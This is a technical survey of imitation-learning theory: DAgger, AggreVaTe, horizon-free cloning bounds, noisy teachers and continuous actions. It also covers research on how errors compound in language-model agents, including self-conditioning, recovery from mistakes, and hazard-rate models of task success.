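DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use the example of a car near a cliff to show how this can go wrong. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert almost all the time.

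Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on the costs of actions. For each training run, it picks a random step $t$. The learner acts until step $t$, then tries an action that may be chosen at random. The expert takes over and completes the task, and the algorithm records the total cost from step $t$ onward. As in DAgger, each new policy trains on the data from all iterations, but it learns to choose actions that let the expert finish at low cost.

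The coding student might work for 11 turns and try reverting a file on the twelfth before the teacher finishes the task. If the patch passes the tests, that counts in favor of reverting. If the student instead deletes a file the teacher can't replace, the teacher fails and the deletion gets a large penalty. A harmless difference in search terms gets no penalty, whereas DAgger would have counted it and the deletion equally, as one disagreement each.

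With enough iterations, AggreVaTe's excess cost is at most $T\epsilon_{\text{class}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the smallest average extra cost per decision that any policy in the class could achieve on the collected states. The bound has no separate factor of $u$ because $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ already accounts for how serious each mistake is. Irreversible mistakes can still make $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ large, but training now favors avoiding them first when the learner's capacity is limited.

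This information takes more runs to collect than DAgger's labels. An 80-turn run gives DAgger 80 labeled states but gives AggreVaTe the cost of only one action. AggreVaTe also requires an expert who can take control and someone to measure the cost, and DAgger requires neither. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger until the policy is reasonable, then refining it with AggreVaTe.

AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is much better than the learner could ever become. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road quickly and easily, so turning onto it looks like a good choice. The learner takes that turn and eventually falls, even though it could have managed the safe road. A small student of a very strong teacher could have the same problem with a strategy that only the teacher can complete.

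Ross and Bagnell's second algorithm, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), swaps the roles of expert and learner. The expert can perform the task up to a random point, and the learner then tries an action and finishes by itself, so the recorded cost reflects what the learner can do. The guarantee then depends on how closely the starting states resemble those that the best policy in the class would visit. If the expert always takes the narrow road, it provides no starting states on the safe road.

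## When imitation alone is enough and when it is not

DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training, and many developers have only recordings. Foster and colleagues prove that recordings can be enough. Under their assumptions, if a task is scored pass or fail, their bound on a cloned student's shortfall does not grow with the task's length. For a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state, the bound is

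$$J(\pi_e) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$J$ is now the expected total reward instead of the expected cost, so the left side is how much less reward the student earns on average than the expert, which theorists call the student's *regret*. $R$ is the most reward a run can earn, and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. $\Pi$ is the *policy class*, the set of policies training can choose from, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in it. The guarantee fails with probability at most $\delta$.

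Suppose the class contains a million policies, the developer has 5,000 runs, and the only reward is 1 for a patch that passes the tests. With $\delta = 0.05$, the student's success rate is at most 2.8 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 80 steps or 8,000. The older analysis of cloning gives a bound with an extra factor of $H$, the number of steps.

The result depends on *realizability*, meaning the class contains the expert's policy exactly. If it doesn't, the problem is *misspecified*. The student must also use the same parameters at every step, and the total reward must stay within $R$ however long the run is. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, which is still better than quadratic growth.

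### Counting runs instead of steps

The proof is easiest to follow when every policy in the class is deterministic. For each candidate policy, let $\rho$ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. As in Ross and Bagnell's proof, the two visit the same states until they first disagree, so $\rho$ is the same whichever one is in control. A run without a disagreement earns what the expert would have earned, and any other run loses at most $R$. The regret is therefore at most $R\rho$.

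Training discards any candidate that disagrees with a recording. A candidate with $\rho = 10\%$ has about one chance in 38,000 of agreeing with the expert throughout 100 recorded runs. In general, a candidate survives $n$ recordings with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\rho}$. Adding up these probabilities over the whole class shows that, except with probability $\delta$, every survivor has

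$$\rho \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of a run never enters the calculation, because a single disagreement is enough to rule a candidate out.

The older analysis reached a worse result by combining two worst cases that can't occur together. It first bounded the error rate per step, $\epsilon$, by about $\log|\Pi|/n$. A student gets close to that limit if it errs at every step of the few runs in which it errs at all. The analysis then multiplied by $RH$ to account for each error's consequences. That factor is only necessary if each bad run contains a single, ruinous error, as in Ross and Bagnell's trap example, and in that case $\epsilon$ is only $\rho/H$. The $T^2\epsilon$ bound is still correct, but it is pessimistic here because $\epsilon$ does not measure how the errors are spread over runs.

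A neural network outputs probabilities, so it never matches a recording perfectly. The logarithmic loss handles this by summing $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over a run, which gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the student would take the expert's whole sequence of actions in the recorded states. Minimizing the sum therefore fits the student to whole runs, even though the computer processes one token at a time. Foster and colleagues use a standard result on maximum likelihood to show that the student's runs then have nearly the same distribution as the expert's. They prove that the *squared Hellinger distance* between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The regret is at most $4R$ times this distance.

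Training doesn't have to reach the exact minimum. If the student's loss per run is slightly above the best possible, the bound rises by about $R$ times that amount. But developers usually track loss per token, and an excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 8 over an 8,000-token run, which is so large that the bound no longer guarantees anything.

### What interaction can still add

For dense rewards, no method can improve on this result for every policy class, even if it can query the expert. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which an expert who recovers from a mistake loses at most 1 in total reward. Every algorithm, with or without queries, has an expected regret of at least a constant times $H/n$ for some choice of reward and expert.

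Interaction regains its advantage when each step has its own policy. The number of policy combinations then multiplies at every step, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to the horizon $H$. Cloning's regret becomes linear in $H$ for pass-or-fail tasks and quadratic for dense rewards, and DAgger can do better if mistakes are easy to repair. This reconciles the new theorem with the earlier results of Rajaraman and colleagues, who studied policies of this kind.

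Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In a two-step example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but correcting a bad first action is simple. A cloned student has to learn the complicated pattern because its recordings contain no corrections. DAgger can teach the correction in only a few runs, even if the student learns the first step badly. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but a coding agent could face something similar, since predicting exactly which file a teacher would open first may be much harder than learning to close an irrelevant one.

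Language-model teachers usually sample their actions, which weakens the guarantee. With such a teacher, regret falls roughly as $R\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. For pass-or-fail tasks, the bound still has no factor of $H$. For dense rewards, the number of recordings needed can grow with $H^2$ even if the student can query the expert, unless each action changes the expected outcome only slightly.

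### Tests on tasks of different lengths

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on tasks whose length they could change. Each student started from random parameters but had the same architecture as its expert, so by design it could represent the expert's policy. They also rescaled the rewards so that longer runs didn't earn more.

The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and in BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots at approaching enemies. As the horizon grew, the student's regret stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples. In these tasks, the rule the student must learn is the same whether the run is long or short.

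In the text-generation test, a small transformer received the beginning of a sequence with three kinds of brackets and had to close every bracket in the right order. A second transformer learned from its output. Here, by contrast, regret rose with the length of the sequence when the number of recordings was fixed. The paper's introduction describes performance in this test as largely independent of the horizon, which is more favorable than the detailed results. Regret also rose slightly in a driving game in which a car avoids obstacles.

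Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the expert's policy, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences. This fits the theorem, because a more complex policy class has a larger $\log|\Pi|$. A measure based on the size of the expert's parameters did grow with length, strongly for the bracket task and mildly for the car task, though it is only a rough proxy for complexity. If longer tasks need a more complex policy, as seems likely in software engineering, a student could do worse on them even without compounding errors.

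These tests don't show how much the logarithmic loss matters in practice. In Walker2d and the driving game, students trained on squared error did about as well as those trained on the logarithmic loss.

### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by what would happen with unlimited recordings. In the *Easy* regime, the student can represent the expert's policy, so more recordings drive its error to zero. In the *Goldilocks* regime, it can't, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the student will reach. Running the student in a simulator then shows which states it visits, and training can give more weight to the recordings of those states. In the *Hard* regime, the student can't represent the expert's policy and reaches states missing from the recordings, so training requires asking the expert what to do there.

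Spencer and colleagues found that the benchmarks commonly used at the time were in the Easy regime, and that plain cloning did very well on them. The flat curve in Walker2d is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence about tasks in the other regimes.

A coding agent has something like a simulator, because it can run commands in a copy of the project. But a good teacher's recordings contain few states like the ones a weak student reaches after its worst mistakes. So if the student can't represent its teacher, its problem is probably Hard.

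The regimes don't specify how many recordings are enough. If the teacher makes random mistakes or the task has continuous actions, the student may need an impractical number of recordings, even if it could represent the right policy.

### When the student cannot represent the teacher

Minimizing the logarithmic loss can select the wrong student when the policy class is misspecified. For example, suppose the teacher is deterministic, the task has 100 steps and the class contains only two policies. Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 99% of tasks, but on the other 1% it gives the teacher's action only 10% probability at every step. Student B gives the teacher's action 99% probability at every step of every task.

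Student A departs from the teacher in about 1% of its runs and student B in 63%. Training still selects B, because B's average loss is 1.0 per run and A's is 2.3. More recordings only make this choice more certain. If runs were 10 steps long, training would also select B, but B would depart from the teacher in only 10% of runs, while A would still depart in about 1%. The harm done by choosing B therefore grows as runs get longer.

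Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure this harm with an *approximation factor*. This is the largest possible ratio, given unlimited data, of the selected student's squared Hellinger distance from the teacher to that of the best student in the class. They prove that under the logarithmic loss the factor can grow in proportion to $H$, even when no student assigns extreme probabilities. If a student can assign zero probability to an action the teacher takes, the factor is unbounded, because a single such action makes the loss infinite.

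A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can avoid the unlimited case by mixing a small share of them into the student's probabilities during training. This keeps the loss finite and reduces the factor to roughly $H$, apart from logarithmic terms and a dependence on the allowed failure probability. This isn't possible with a black-box teacher.

Rohatgi and colleagues call the remaining factor of $H$ the *next-token prediction barrier*. They consider methods that set the student's policy one step at a time, using the teacher's policy up to that step and the student's policy from earlier steps. Even with the teacher's exact policy, any such method has an approximation factor at least proportional to $H$ on some problems. The proof also covers some interactive methods, including DAgger's predecessor, forward training, so training on the student's own states doesn't automatically remove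 the barrier.

The barrier limits what anyone can prove about step-by-step losses in general, but it doesn't predict a failure that a developer would notice. The problem in the proof has a separate policy for each step, unlike a language model, and its best student is already within a squared distance of $2^{-H}$ of the teacher, where $H$ is the number of steps. At 100 steps that is about $10^{-30}$, and a squared distance a hundred times as large is still negligible. The separate result for the logarithmic loss is more worrying in practice because it also applies when the best student's distance from the teacher is large enough to matter.

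The recordings contain enough information to choose well. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator, which compares candidates in pairs by the probability each gives to a whole run and caps the influence of any single run. In the two-student example, A gives the teacher's run a probability of 100% on 99 tasks out of 100, while B gives it 37%. A does very badly on the remaining task, but the cap limits the effect of that failure, so the method chooses A. The method's approximation factor stays constant regardless of task length.

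But the $\rho$-estimator has to find a policy that compares well with every rival in the class, which is impractical for a large network. A faster algorithm may not exist. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant even for a simple class of models that is linear in fixed features.

Foster and colleagues show that cloning keeps its horizon-free guarantee despite misspecification if some student is close to the teacher by a stricter measure. This measure heavily penalizes a student for giving almost no probability to even one of the teacher's runs. Student A is not close by this measure because of the 1% of tasks it can't do. Neither is a small language model that can do most of its teacher's tasks but is completely unable to do a few.

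### When the teacher makes mistakes

The student may be able to represent the right policy but have a teacher that doesn't always follow it. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model such a teacher as a mixture:

$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi_e + \eta\,\nu$$

At each step, the teacher follows the clean policy $\pi_e$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise takes an action from a noise distribution $\nu$. The student sees only the noisy teacher but is supposed to do as well as the clean policy.

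This is a more ambitious goal than the one in the horizon-free theorem, which still applies if the student only has to match the noisy teacher's actual performance, mistakes included. The difficulty described here arises only when the student should do what the teacher would have done without those mistakes.

For cloning, Sriraman and colleagues prove that the squared Hellinger distance between the student and the clean policy is at most a constant times

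$$(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\kappa$ limits the ratio between the noise's probability of producing an action and that of each policy being compared, over the actions that policy takes. It equals 1 if all the policies are deterministic. The bound generously assumes that the learner knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$. Sriraman and colleagues also construct problems in which no method that uses only recordings can avoid the exponential growth.

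The table shows the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, by which the noise multiplies the number of recordings in the bound.

| Steps ($H$) | Recordings with no noisy action ($\eta = 0.05$) | Factor at $\eta = 0.05$ | Factor at $\eta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 14 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 187 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 0.004% | 31,600 | 7.6 |

The second column explains the growth. In the worst case, one noisy action leads to states where the rest of the run gives no information about the clean policy. Only recordings with no earlier noise then show what to do near the end of the task, and these become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. A real coding teacher that mistypes a command usually corrects it and continues, so the rest of its recording is still useful.

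Querying the noisy teacher on the student's states avoids the problem. The teacher's answer may be wrong, but the student acts on its own choice, so the noise spoils one label and leaves the rest of the run intact. Sriraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). It keeps a weight for each policy in the class and runs the weighted mixture. At every state the mixture visits, it asks the teacher for an action and shifts weight toward the policies that gave that action a higher probability. The number of rounds it needs is at most proportional to

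$$\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{(1-\eta)^2\,d^2}$$

where $d$ is the squared distance the developer is willing to accept.

At $\eta = 0.05$, going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the interactive bound by 4 and the cloning bound by 169. But the interactive bound starts much higher, and it depends on $d^2$ where the cloning bound depends on $d$. If we ignore constants and set $d$ to 0.1, the cloning bound is still lower at 200 steps. Because it grows exponentially and the interactive bound grows polynomially, it becomes the higher of the two somewhere between 200 and 300 steps. These formulas alone therefore don't justify interaction for a task of 100 steps.

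A second algorithm, NAILGUN, has a stronger guarantee and works even when the noise distribution is unknown. It requires a deterministic clean policy, a known upper limit on $\eta$, and noise that spreads over many actions instead of concentrating on one wrong action. Under those conditions, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon. With noise of up to 5% spread thinly over a large vocabulary, the factor is about 1.1, compared with 187 for cloning at 100 steps. These conditions can fail if a teacher repeats the same mistake whenever a certain situation arises, because the student can't distinguish the mistake from the intended policy.

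### Tests with noisy teachers

In the first of two tests by Sriraman and colleagues, small transformers had to add 31 digits modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and write the running total after each digit. In the noisy version, the teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time. Once a total was wrong, the teacher wrote random digits for the rest of the run. Only about 0.3% of the recorded runs contained no error.

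Cloning learned faster than the interactive methods when the recordings were clean. When they were noisy, it learned nothing and standard on-policy distillation also failed, but two practical variants of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. In standard on-policy distillation the student samples each token, and in this experiment one unlucky sample makes all of the teacher's later advice random. In the NAIL variants, the student instead picks its most probable token at each step.

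This noise is close to the worst case in the theory, so the test confirms that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. Sriraman and colleagues also tried shorter sums and less noise. In some of those tests, a little noise made cloning learn faster, possibly because the recordings then included unusual states.

The second test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The teacher was the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which solved 9% of the problems before training. The "clean" teacher sampled at a temperature of 1, the normal setting, and solved 60%. The "noisy" teacher sampled at a temperature of 4, which makes unlikely tokens far more probable. It often wrote gibberish and solved none of the problems.

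With the noisy teacher, cloning left the student worse than before training, and standard on-policy distillation failed too. The paper is inconsistent about NAIL. Its main text reports that only one of the two variants worked, while an appendix reports that both surpassed the untrained student. No developer would choose a teacher that never gets an answer right, so this experiment tests the mechanism in an extreme case.

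The result with the clean teacher is more relevant to ordinary distillation. All the interactive methods clearly outperformed cloning, and two reached about 40%. Sriraman and colleagues think misspecification is likely here, since the teacher has almost four times as many parameters as the student. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't train a student of the teacher's size for comparison. The methods also used the same number of prompts but different amounts of computation. An interactive run took about 24 hours and a cloning run about 3, though the researchers attribute much of the difference to an inefficient setup.

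### Why continuous actions are different

A robot's actions are often continuous quantities such as angles and forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a student's error in use can then be exponentially larger in $H$ than its error on the expert's recordings. This can happen even when the system is *stable*, meaning that the effects of a small push die away quickly, and the expert is deterministic, with actions that change smoothly with the state.

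The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. A student can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. A student that did nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't be imitating the expert. If it imitates the expert, its policy amplifies small deviations in at least one system. If each step multiplied a deviation by 1.1, for instance, an error of one millimeter would grow to about 14 meters after 100 steps.

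The lower bound applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, as long as the student's policy is smooth and any randomness in it doesn't depend on the state. More complex policies can avoid it. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a plain cloned network accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and improved further when it predicted and executed four or eight actions at a time. Taking random actions or no action led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the system was stable by itself.

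Even plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's recorded runs are spread out enough over the possible states. Pomerleau's shifted road images served a similar purpose. But if the system itself can be unstable, no method can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case without further interaction.

The result doesn't carry over to language models because tokens are discrete. A student that gives the right token a probability of 99.9% will usually write that token, and its next state is then exactly the teacher's. A robot that should turn its wheel by 10 degrees might turn it by 10.01, so it departs from the expert slightly at almost every step. The probability of at least one disagreement, $\rho$, is then close to 1 from the start, so the bound $R\rho$ is useless.

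Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet regret there didn't grow with the horizon. This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns specially constructed systems. The horizon-free theorem may not explain the flat curve, though. It requires the student's runs to be close to the expert's in Hellinger distance, which Simchowitz and colleagues point out isn't achievable for deterministic policies with continuous actions. The curve may instead be flat because small deviations do little harm in Walker2d.

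### A small language model copying a large one

Several assumptions behind the horizon-free guarantee are reasonable for distilled agents. Language models choose from a finite set of tokens and use the same parameters for every token. A pass-or-fail test caps the total reward at 1. The teacher usually samples its output, so the slower rate for stochastic experts applies, but that rate also has no factor of $H$ for a pass-or-fail task.

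The most doubtful assumption is realizability, which means that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly. A student with the same architecture as its teacher can do this in principle, but Sriraman and colleagues note that on-policy distillation has outperformed cloning in such cases too, and they offer noisy teachers as an explanation. A student with a tenth of the parameters probably can't copy everything. A student that sees less of the history than its teacher did may also be unable to reproduce the teacher's choices, whatever its size.

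A large teacher makes mistakes, but it is unclear whether they resemble the noise in the model. Keeping only the runs that pass the tests removes some of the mistakes and leaves any that the teacher later repaired. Those repairs could be useful examples of recovery. If the teacher's mistakes are systematic, neither cloning nor querying it would reveal the clean policy.

The guarantee also doesn't help predict a particular student's score. If we count every setting of 32 billion 16-bit parameters as a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$, and a bound based on a few thousand recordings is far above 1. Other complexity measures could give a smaller number, but the theorem's practical use is to describe how regret changes with the horizon rather than to estimate the size of the regret.

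Most of these judgments about large models are untested. The language experiments in these papers use bracket sequences, sums and short math problems, and none involves an agent that acts over many turns and reads the environment's output. The papers also don't measure how far the best possible small student is from a large teacher, or whether that distance grows as tasks get longer. Without those measurements, we can only guess whether a distilled coding agent is in the Easy regime or the Hard one.

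## Measuring error accumulation in language models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are bound to fail on long outputs because they write one token after another. The wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* preserves his wording. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the tree of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

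which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun wrote that training can lower $e$ but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that don't generate text this way. He was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

If errors are independent and any one of them is fatal, as in the earlier case, a model with $e$ at 1% gets a 100-token answer right 37% of the time. An 80-turn coding rollout of 8,000 tokens would succeed about once in $10^{35}$ attempts. For the rollout to succeed half the time, the model could make an error on only about one token in 11,500. These figures do not come from Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound.

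### Three doubtful premises

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. We need to test whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Dependence between errors can help as well as hurt. When errors cluster in a few runs, as in Ross and Bagnell's trap example, the other runs have no errors.

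Many errors can also be repaired, or aren't really errors. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) states the argument formally for a prompt with a single correct response, but a coding agent can usually fix a bug in several ways and can undo a bad edit.

The third premise is that every token matters equally. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, split the tokens into $k$ key tokens and a remainder that is much easier to get right:

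$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Earlier research estimated that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. If the error rate is 1% on those tokens and 0.01% on the rest, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, success still falls exponentially, to 0.005% at 10,000 tokens. The more hopeful forecasts by Arbuzov and colleagues depend on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the text. They offer this as a hypothesis and describe their paper as a synthesis of other people's evidence. The 9% figure also counts tokens that depend on distant context, which aren't necessarily the ones where an error would ruin a task.

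LeCun's formula can even support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$ if its accuracy per step is $p$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate on each step completes 69 steps without an error about half the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps, although a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

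### A running total

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does. An agent may fail a long task because it planned badly or lacked knowledge, so they designed a task that requires neither planning nor outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned an integer between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result.

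Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. The best model, Qwen3 32B, still made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward doesn't by itself explain the decline.

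Accuracy might have fallen because the transcript grew longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes led it to make more. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

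They call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to training models to produce likely continuations, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes. This is the pattern in Kääriäinen's example, and it resembles exposure bias. The planted errors were artificial, though, so a model's own mistakes could have a larger or smaller effect.

Increasing model size removed most of the accuracy loss caused by length, but it did not remove self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

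Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier mistakes, at least in the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step wasn't enough. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for success instead of a likely continuation. The thinking models may instead have worked out each turn afresh, since the software deleted their earlier reasoning and they didn't refer back to earlier answers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

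Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns also helped. This works here because the last total contains everything the model needs, which is rarely true of a coding task. Asking models to recheck their previous totals had mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window and contained errors themselves.

In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give the final total in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5, with reasoning, added 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, while Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. These models are all at least a year old.

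Keeping a running total is much simpler than real agent work, and one mistake counts as failure even if the model later corrects it. Sinha and colleagues therefore also read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These judgments are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do.

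### Repeated mistakes and recoveries

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the planted-error test on the frontier models of late 2026, but several newer studies are relevant. The closest, *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), measured how a failed tool call in the transcript affects the next call in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failing call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the transcript recorded the call and its error message.

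Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The repetition hardly changed, and he attributes 83% of the effect to the mere presence of the call's text. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. These results support the idea that models copy their own mistakes, but only for models far smaller than those people use for long coding tasks.

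*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up with the Qwen3 models, found a different reason for errors to increase. The models had to recognize records they had already seen, process the current record and keep a count. Only the recognition errors increased over time. The models missed records that had last appeared long before and mistook new records for old ones. Some of the decline on long tasks may therefore come from greater demands on memory, and correcting earlier mistakes wouldn't fix that part.

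Agents on realistic tasks also do worse after a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent that ran on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Unlike the planted-error test, this comparison doesn't hold the task fixed, so part of the gap may exist because difficult edits are more likely to fail more than once.

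Agents nevertheless often recover from their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in runs by computer-use and web agents. The agents corrected 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks on their own. Half of the recoveries took at most two steps on desktop tasks and at most three on web tasks. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%.

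Agents that corrected all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks, compared with 20.6% for agents that corrected none. This doesn't prove that recovery caused the success, because both are more likely on easy tasks. Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once the agent has fixed the local problem, whereas *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a recovery only if the agent goes on to solve the task.

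*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model to show how much recovery can matter. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of acquiring an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal. An agent that never corrects errors survives 100 steps about 11% of the time. With a 50% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, it survives about 77% of the time. The error rate is the same in both cases, so LeCun's formula would give 5% for both. These parameters are illustrative and don't come from a real agent.

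### Ord's half-life

The research organization METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, measures how long people take, and fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of human time.

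The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, each agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing is the same for every minute the task would take a person. Success then halves with each fixed increase in task length, like the remaining quantity of a radioactive substance:

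$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time and $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks. It should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through two one-hour stretches. To find the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, we solve $2^{-t/60} = 0.8$:

$$t = 60 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 60 \times 0.322 \approx 19 \text{ minutes}$$

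Three 19-minute stretches make up almost an hour, and $0.8^3$ is about 51%.

Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that the agent must all get right, and that agents at the time weren't good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

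Ord's formula has the same form as LeCun's, but it measures task length in minutes of human work instead of tokens. It is easier to defend because Ord fitted it to the results of whole tasks, which already reflect any mistakes the agents corrected.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, $k$, lets the hazard change as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$ and declines when $k$ is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

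The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The log-logistic curve is the type METR uses. Its slope puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is about the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% success up to | 99% success up to | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 25% | 0.4% |
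| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 35% | 9% |
| Log-logistic | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 33% | 11% |

The curves agree near the middle, where METR has the most information, and differ widely at the ends. Ord concludes that the 99% horizon is very uncertain, even though much useful work needs that level of reliability.

### Does the hazard really fall within a task?

A hazard curve can decline even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose an agent survives each hour of an easy task with probability 90% and each hour of a hard one with probability 10%, so its hazard is constant within each task. If half the tasks of every length are easy, it succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much less dangerous than the first because most of the tasks that the agent survives for the first hour are easy.

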